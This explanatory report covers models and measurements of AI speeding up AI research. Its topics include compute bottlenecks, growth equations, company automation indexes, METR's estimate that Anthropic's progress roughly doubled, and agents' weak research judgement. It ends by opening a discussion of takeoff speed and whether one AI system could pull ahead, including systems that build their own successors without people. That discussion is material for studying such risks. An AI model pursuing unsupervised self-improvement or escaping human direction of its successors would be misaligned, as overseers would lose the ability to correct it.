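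R = [γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- R is research effort, which takes the place of L in Jones's equation.
- K is experimental compute.
- L is research labour, human or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is above 1 if labour and compute replace each other easily and below 1 if they don't. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.5, and experimental compute (K) and AI labour (L) both start at 1, so research effort (R) also starts at 1. AI labour then grows a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, s is ½ and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, s is −1 and research effort rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 1.98.

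| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | r needed to keep accelerating at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 30 | 2,550 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 101 |

The last column uses the more general condition from Cunningham and colleagues, in which r times the percentage gain in research effort from 1% better software must exceed 1. With hard substitution, research effort cannot exceed 2. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% of labour adds only 0.01% to research effort, so no plausible r meets the condition.

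Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens as AI labour grows without limit. If σ is above 1, the ordinary condition applies. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, where r is 1.39, progress would therefore slow down if γ were above about 28%. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if software gets easier to improve as it gets better. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

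Research effort could still grow a great deal before a shortage of computing power capped it. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, were 0.5 but compute had a weight of only 0.1, research effort could rise almost tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped it.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changes in wages and the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

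The first version of the model treats all experimental compute alike and estimates σ at 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. The second counts only experiments near the scale of the company's largest models and estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

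The two versions disagree because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest training runs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. But their largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

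The second version also weakens an argument from Eth and Davidson, who expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve experiments and the largest training runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. To get around this limit, researchers would have to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and more research might improve this.

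One piece of evidence for the second version is that taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right. But the second version depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

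The first estimate isn't secure either. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. The data also describe human researchers, almost entirely from before AI did much of the work. The study therefore shows that it matters whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

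### Methods that need large training runs

The compute needed for training could also limit the loop. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They changed one technique at a time in small models and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. The techniques they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for techniques they hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

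The techniques also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the type of network common in language research before the transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest standard of prediction to 29-fold at a higher one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a much larger total:

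| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| Techniques that help about equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and together make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically, so a developer limited to small training runs would have missed most of the decade's progress.

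This depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, so a small error in the trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023 models. There is also a 6.5-fold gap between the total and the original estimate, which better data or untested techniques might explain. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. The basic finding that some methods help mainly at large scale is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

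The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger modern transformers with an LSTM and find that efficiency improves by about 63% a year. Compared with a plain transformer, the same series doesn't improve after an initial doubling. An r based on the first comparison could be high even if researchers were finding nothing new.

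In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme model, better methods can raise capability only up to the square of training compute. At that limit, automated researchers could improve their methods a millionfold and still be unable to train a more capable successor. Doubling training compute would quadruple the limit. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so progress in this model could still be very fast, but the supply of chips would limit its speed.

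They replied that companies with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that suit small runs. Gundlach and colleagues identify an obstacle to this search. Researchers test ideas in runs much smaller than the final one, where a method that works best at full size may look unremarkable, or even worse than the method it would replace.

### Data

The supply of internet text may fall behind demand after 2028, but researchers disagree about how much this would slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views. One is that most better methods help a model learn more from the same text, which has the same effect as adding text. The other, from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, some gains credited to better algorithms came from finding and cleaning better data, and automated researchers would have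 to keep doing that work.

Some of this work, such as removing duplicated and low-quality pages from training text, yields most of its gains the first time. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains from the later stages of training, where developers can produce new tasks and AI can help design them.

AI research has many tasks that a computer can check, and practising on them reduces a model's need for human text. But every attempt uses computing power, so a company would ease its shortage of data by increasing its demand for chips.

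A lack of data therefore seems more likely to limit which skills the loop improves than to stop it. AI could keep getting better at finding improved algorithms while its medical or managerial skills lagged behind because feedback in those fields is slower.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Jones's equation counts researchers but doesn't account for differences in their ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding copies of a mediocre AI researcher has the same weakness, because copies can't do a task that the original can't.

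The economists Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, and Benjamin Jones make a weak-link argument. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks AI can't do come to limit the whole as the others become easier. In 2017 they and Philippe Aghion published a model of automation that Tadepalli adapts to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later paper by Benjamin Jones for the related point that extra computing power for running AI researchers becomes less valuable as computing power outgrows the number of people.

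In Tadepalli's model, the people move to whatever tasks remain. With AI labour unlimited, the most research that a fixed staff can support, compared with what it could do alone, is:

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, instead of comparing labour with compute. If σ is 0 and AI does 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10, the same tenfold limit as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which still means hard substitution but gives much higher ceilings:

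| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort with AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff | With 10,000 times | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the research tasks, increasing its labour from 100 to 10,000 times that of the human staff adds almost nothing to research effort. If it can do 99% of them, the same increase raises research effort 77-fold.

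In this model, the loop can accelerate even if AI never does every task, as long as each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the ceiling and the AI labour that a company gets from its chips. A faster rise in one can't make up for a slow rise in the other.

Tadepalli estimates the second return from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and data on how long such tasks take people. The central estimate is 3.45, well above the required 1. The central estimate for the first return, the amount of AI labour per chip, is 1.07, only just above 1. Both uncertainty ranges include values that would make the loop fade, and the loop accelerated in 49% of simulated cases. Labour per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of cases. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs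 together.

That 49% shouldn't be taken as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out experimental and training compute, and a shortage of chips for either would lower the probability. The estimate for hard tasks also relies on AI completing longer tasks of the kinds METR tests. If progress is limited by judgement about which experiments deserve a month of computing time, success on longer software tasks may not show whether that judgement is improving.

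Weak links can also exist within the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe what would happen if AI could improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of a training run, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI might therefore cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the steps it can improve have little room left for improvement, and an observer could easily mistake the early months of that spurt for the start of an explosion.

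### More chips and more money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. Over a longer period, AI could help increase computing power by designing better chips, helping to build more, or earning the money to buy them.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. Chip production may have the highest odds partly because a company can build a second chip factory without new ideas, so diminishing returns to research matter less.

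The loops that look most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because new chips and factories take years to build. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore hold back a software explosion for several years, even if AI eventually relieved the shortage.

Revenue takes effect sooner. A more capable model attracts customers and investors, and its developer can spend their money on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly under way at individual companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. These companies still rely on outside investment for most of their spending, so investors' expectations currently matter more than sales. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't do so as easily when chip factories are full.

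Growth in the wider economy would be a stronger source of money, but there is little sign of it yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

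### When linked loops accelerate

Two feedback loops that would each fade on their own can keep each other going. Davidson and colleagues show that, in a model with any number of linked sectors, growth becomes explosive if the links together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The model includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

An example with two sectors, software and chips, shows how to combine the links. The made-up numbers below give the percentage by which each sector's monthly improvement rises when software or chips become 1% better:

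| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly improvement in software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Monthly improvement in chips | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A sector accelerates by itself only if a 1% improvement in it raises its own monthly improvement by more than 1%. Here the figure is 0.8% for software and 0.5% for chips, so they fall short by 0.2 and 0.5. The two can still accelerate together if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls. A 1% improvement in chips raises software's monthly improvement by 0.4%, and a 1% improvement in software raises that of chips by 0.3%. The effects multiply to 0.12 and the shortfalls to 0.10, so the pair accelerates. If better chips raised software's monthly improvement by only 0.3%, the effects would multiply to 0.09 and progress would eventually slow.

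The same test can be put in a form that works for any number of sectors. Suppose software becomes 1% better and chips become 0.57% better. The effects in the table then add up to a rise of about 1.03% in the monthly improvement in software and about 0.58% in the monthly improvement in chips. Both rises are slightly larger than the initial improvements in software and chips, so the next round is faster for both. The general method is to find the mix of improvements that the network passes on in the same proportions, then check whether the mix that comes out is larger than the one that went in. The chip link in the example could instead be a link through revenue.

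Acceleration across the network can still start slowly if one of the links takes years to work. Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, which covers several sectors, therefore describes a different event from Chan and colleagues' software-only example. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds even if AI can't do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's condition that the ceiling must keep rising, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

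## What measurements say about AI speeding up AI research

The growth models leave open how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Researchers have tried to find out by testing what AI systems can do and by examining the records of the companies that build them. AI agents still do badly when left to answer an open question on their own, but progress at one leading company appears to have roughly doubled in speed.

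### What AI systems now improve

When a model criticises its own draft and writes a better one, the gain lasts only for that task, because the model's weights do not change. Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep their gains. It builds up a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and it keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests. This improves the code around the language model without changing the model.

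Agents also work on training. In Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it, and uses the result to choose its next change. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many experiments of this kind, including some in which agents beat human experts. In nearly all of those, a computer could score every attempt against a fixed target.

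A few companies say they have used such systems on commercial models. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document for the release doesn't mention this. The Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and said it had handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research. According to Tom's Hardware, MiniMax relied on internal tests that nobody has replicated.

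### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI wrote 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn. These shares show how widely engineers use AI, but not how much faster they work. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

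The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but their research did not necessarily speed up eightfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint.

In a personal post, METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers what the eightfold increase implies. He assumes that coding once took half of a researcher's time, and that every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend all day on the other work and produce twice as many results, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase is impossible under these assumptions, so either the extra code replaces some of the other work, or much of it is less valuable than the code people used to write. A comment on Kwa's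 post describes the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that goes beyond code. The R&D Automation Index rates pieces of the company's research and engineering work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions of the upper levels:

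| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. At AL5, a system would also have to find the problem and deploy the solution by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that it used AI to judge work done by AI and that the field has no standard method for this kind of measurement.

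Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't determine how much AI speeds up research. If AI did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. The other tasks probably also go faster, since AI helps with nearly all of them, but people still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads.

OpenAI says AI assistance is part of practically every team's work. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

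### Time horizons

METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, lets outsiders compare AI systems without relying on company records. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it reaches 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, then a record, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon is more useful to a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking it.

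Long tasks are expensive to create, so METR has few of them. The set it used for Opus 4.5 had only 14 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR considered the upper end of that model's margin of error, over 20 hours, to be mostly noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a January 2026 update raised the number of these tasks to 31. The best systems now finish some AI research tasks that take experts days. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its estimated time horizon depends on extrapolating beyond the tasks METR has tested.

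The tasks are also easy to check, because METR chose software work with clear criteria for success. AI performance is uneven even within such work. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their 2026 models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

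Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that no program can score. Companies have sometimes submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by the automated system AI Scientist-v2 met a workshop's acceptance standard in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that repeating the process would reject about half of the accepted papers.

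Kirgis and colleagues instead found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. They gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked original authors to grade the result. One question was about the structure of the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was trained on. Each agent had internet access, chips for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. It had five days, then a one-day extension.

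The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personalities | Data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments, repairing rented machines that kept crashing, and writing code that reproduced every result. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

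Their judgement was much worse. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal would work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

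Feedback did not fix the two papers. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The tool found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but listed the serious ones among many small ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to start again. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could eventually be used to train better researchers, though two bad papers can't show whether this tool would recognise a good one.

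Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approach to the problem, knew that an AI had written the papers. The weaknesses don't seem to come from one model or its software, since GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software, got similar results on one of the questions. Newer models may do better. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing one next step is easier than directing a project for a week, but the improvement is in the skill that the agents lacked.

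Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving things that a computer can measure, agents that fail this test could still greatly speed up a company's progress.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Its central estimate, published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

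The most specific evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this result, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An outsider looking only at released models could have seen one large jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

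METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about this figure. On a simple reading, progress became 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it roughly 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

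This calculation helps compare METR's figure with Anthropic's earlier statements. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was comparing its present speed with what it would be now without AI, whereas METR compares the present with the past, so the two statements disagree less than they appear to. Even so, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

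Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more. The one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Some of the rise therefore comes from better data and doesn't show that progress sped up further within those weeks.

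Staff gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

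The index behind METR's estimate favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in what models can do. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would make current progress look faster. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

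Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He wrote that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know by how much. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models.

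A doubling of speed is also compatible with a loop that would fade by itself. Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period, though no faster than before. Nobody has observed how a company's progress would change if its staff and chips stopped growing, but Cunningham and colleagues tried to infer this from public data.

### The threshold of 15% per index point

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public measure on which Anthropic based its own version. Models rarely take exactly the same tests, so Epoch AI uses the tests they share to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts all the models on one scale. A point is a small step, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7.

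Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research effort a company gets from a model that scores one point higher. Acceleration sustains itself if:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

- r is the returns to research effort, which they set at 1.
- u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point.
- 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72. This number, written e, is the base of natural logarithms.

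With r at 1, progress speeds up only if u exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, compounded continuously, 4.5 points double the effort, which is just enough to keep progress at the same speed.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no advantage then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, so progress would slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

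Several assumptions affect the result:

- The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues accept. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4% per point.
- The survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.
- Staff productivity isn't the same as research effort, which also depends on computing power. This too makes 9% an overestimate.
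- An average over 16 points hides any rise in the gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that it has been rising. GPT-5 increased research productivity over GPT-4 much more than GPT-2 did over GPT-1.
- The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute on the index. It holds for algorithms only if better methods help as much as extra chips do, which is doubtful because many methods work best in large models.

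The value of r matters most. If research effort tripled each year, the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected would lead to very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
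| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, the estimated gain of 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that row combines a 2026 estimate of algorithmic progress with older figures for the growth of research effort. That growth has probably sped up since, so the true threshold should be higher. The calculation neither rules out such acceleration nor shows that it has begun.

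The answer could change quickly, judging by staff polls at Anthropic, in which reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the newer model scored less than about 4.6 points above Mythos 5, the productivity gain would exceed 15% per point. METR's low opinion of such polls applies both to this doubling and to the fourfold figure behind the 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate u that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. A company that divides its budget sensibly will spend on each input in proportion to what a little more of it would add. The gain per index point then equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by the value of a better model compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies estimate the second factor at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about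 half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, it could not reach the threshold at all. Those studies date from 2023 and may not apply well to current agents, but companies could easily report their spending on AI labour.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, algorithmic progress accelerates if the effects of better algorithms on further progress add up to more than 1. For the broader abilities, they add a term for how the benefit of better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total for algorithms is 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% improvement in algorithms also makes further improvements 0.3% less useful for broad abilities, the total for those abilities is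 0.9 and their progress slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in mathematics, programming and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. Narrow progress could also spread to other fields. For example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from a few examples while in use, which would help in every field.

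In a narrow acceleration, an index of checkable tasks like METR's would rise quickly before anything comparable happened elsewhere. Some of the rise could also be a temporary growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of neural network. Recording each kind of improvement separately would show whether progress was spreading to the harder parts of AI research.

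### Data that companies could publish

Most of the missing numbers exist inside AI companies or would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three kinds above all:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency
- the division of research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI models
- the share of technical advances that AI produces

They also want companies to measure algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes, since a single figure combines gains from better methods with gains from scale. They suggest measuring how much a better model helps by giving different models to randomly chosen researchers and comparing the results. This would replace the self-reports behind the 9% estimate.

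Anthropic's September figures cover only part of this list. The R&D Automation Index rates the work AI does, not the advances it produces. Anthropic also published a breakdown of computing power by purpose, which showed that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July. The growth models instead require the split between experiments and running AI researchers.

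Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to regulators and independent auditors. That could avoid the difficulty McCandlish raised, because auditors could see details that competitors could not. But the public would still have to trust the auditors' judgement, as it has to trust that of the outside researchers who got access for METR's assessment.

### Forecasts of automated research

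In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported on a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

METR's 2026 estimate measures test scores at one company, so it doesn't settle that question. But a pace about twice the old one, three years before the deadline, makes the low forecasts look doubtful. According to thezvi's commentary, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

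In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder prediction, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the prospect of AI automating research, and extrapolations of task length have the same bias towards work that is easy to check.

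These forecasts are also about different events. Research could go three times as fast while people still chose every project, and a system could become able to build a successor that was not much better. Kirgis and colleagues' test bears most directly on Clark's prediction, since a system that builds its successor alone has to decide which ideas to pursue and when to give them up. The team plans to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the agents' papers began to satisfy the original authors, Clark's date would look much more plausible.

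## One system pulling ahead or many advancing together

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only Anthropic. If its rivals sped up at about the same time, several companies would approach superintelligence together. If they didn't, one company or one AI system could end up far ahead. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and they disagree about how fast it would be and how many actors would take part.

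The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether one company pulls ahead. Ten companies could complete a takeoff in the same week, or one company could do it alone over twenty years because it had a monopoly on some vital technology. According to AI Impacts, a research project, Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones, lasting months or years, and fast ones, lasting minutes to days. A faster takeoff does make a single leader more likely, because a rival who starts a month late can catch up during a ten-year takeoff but may have no chance in one that lasts a week.

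### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether one AI system would pull ahead or many would advance together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

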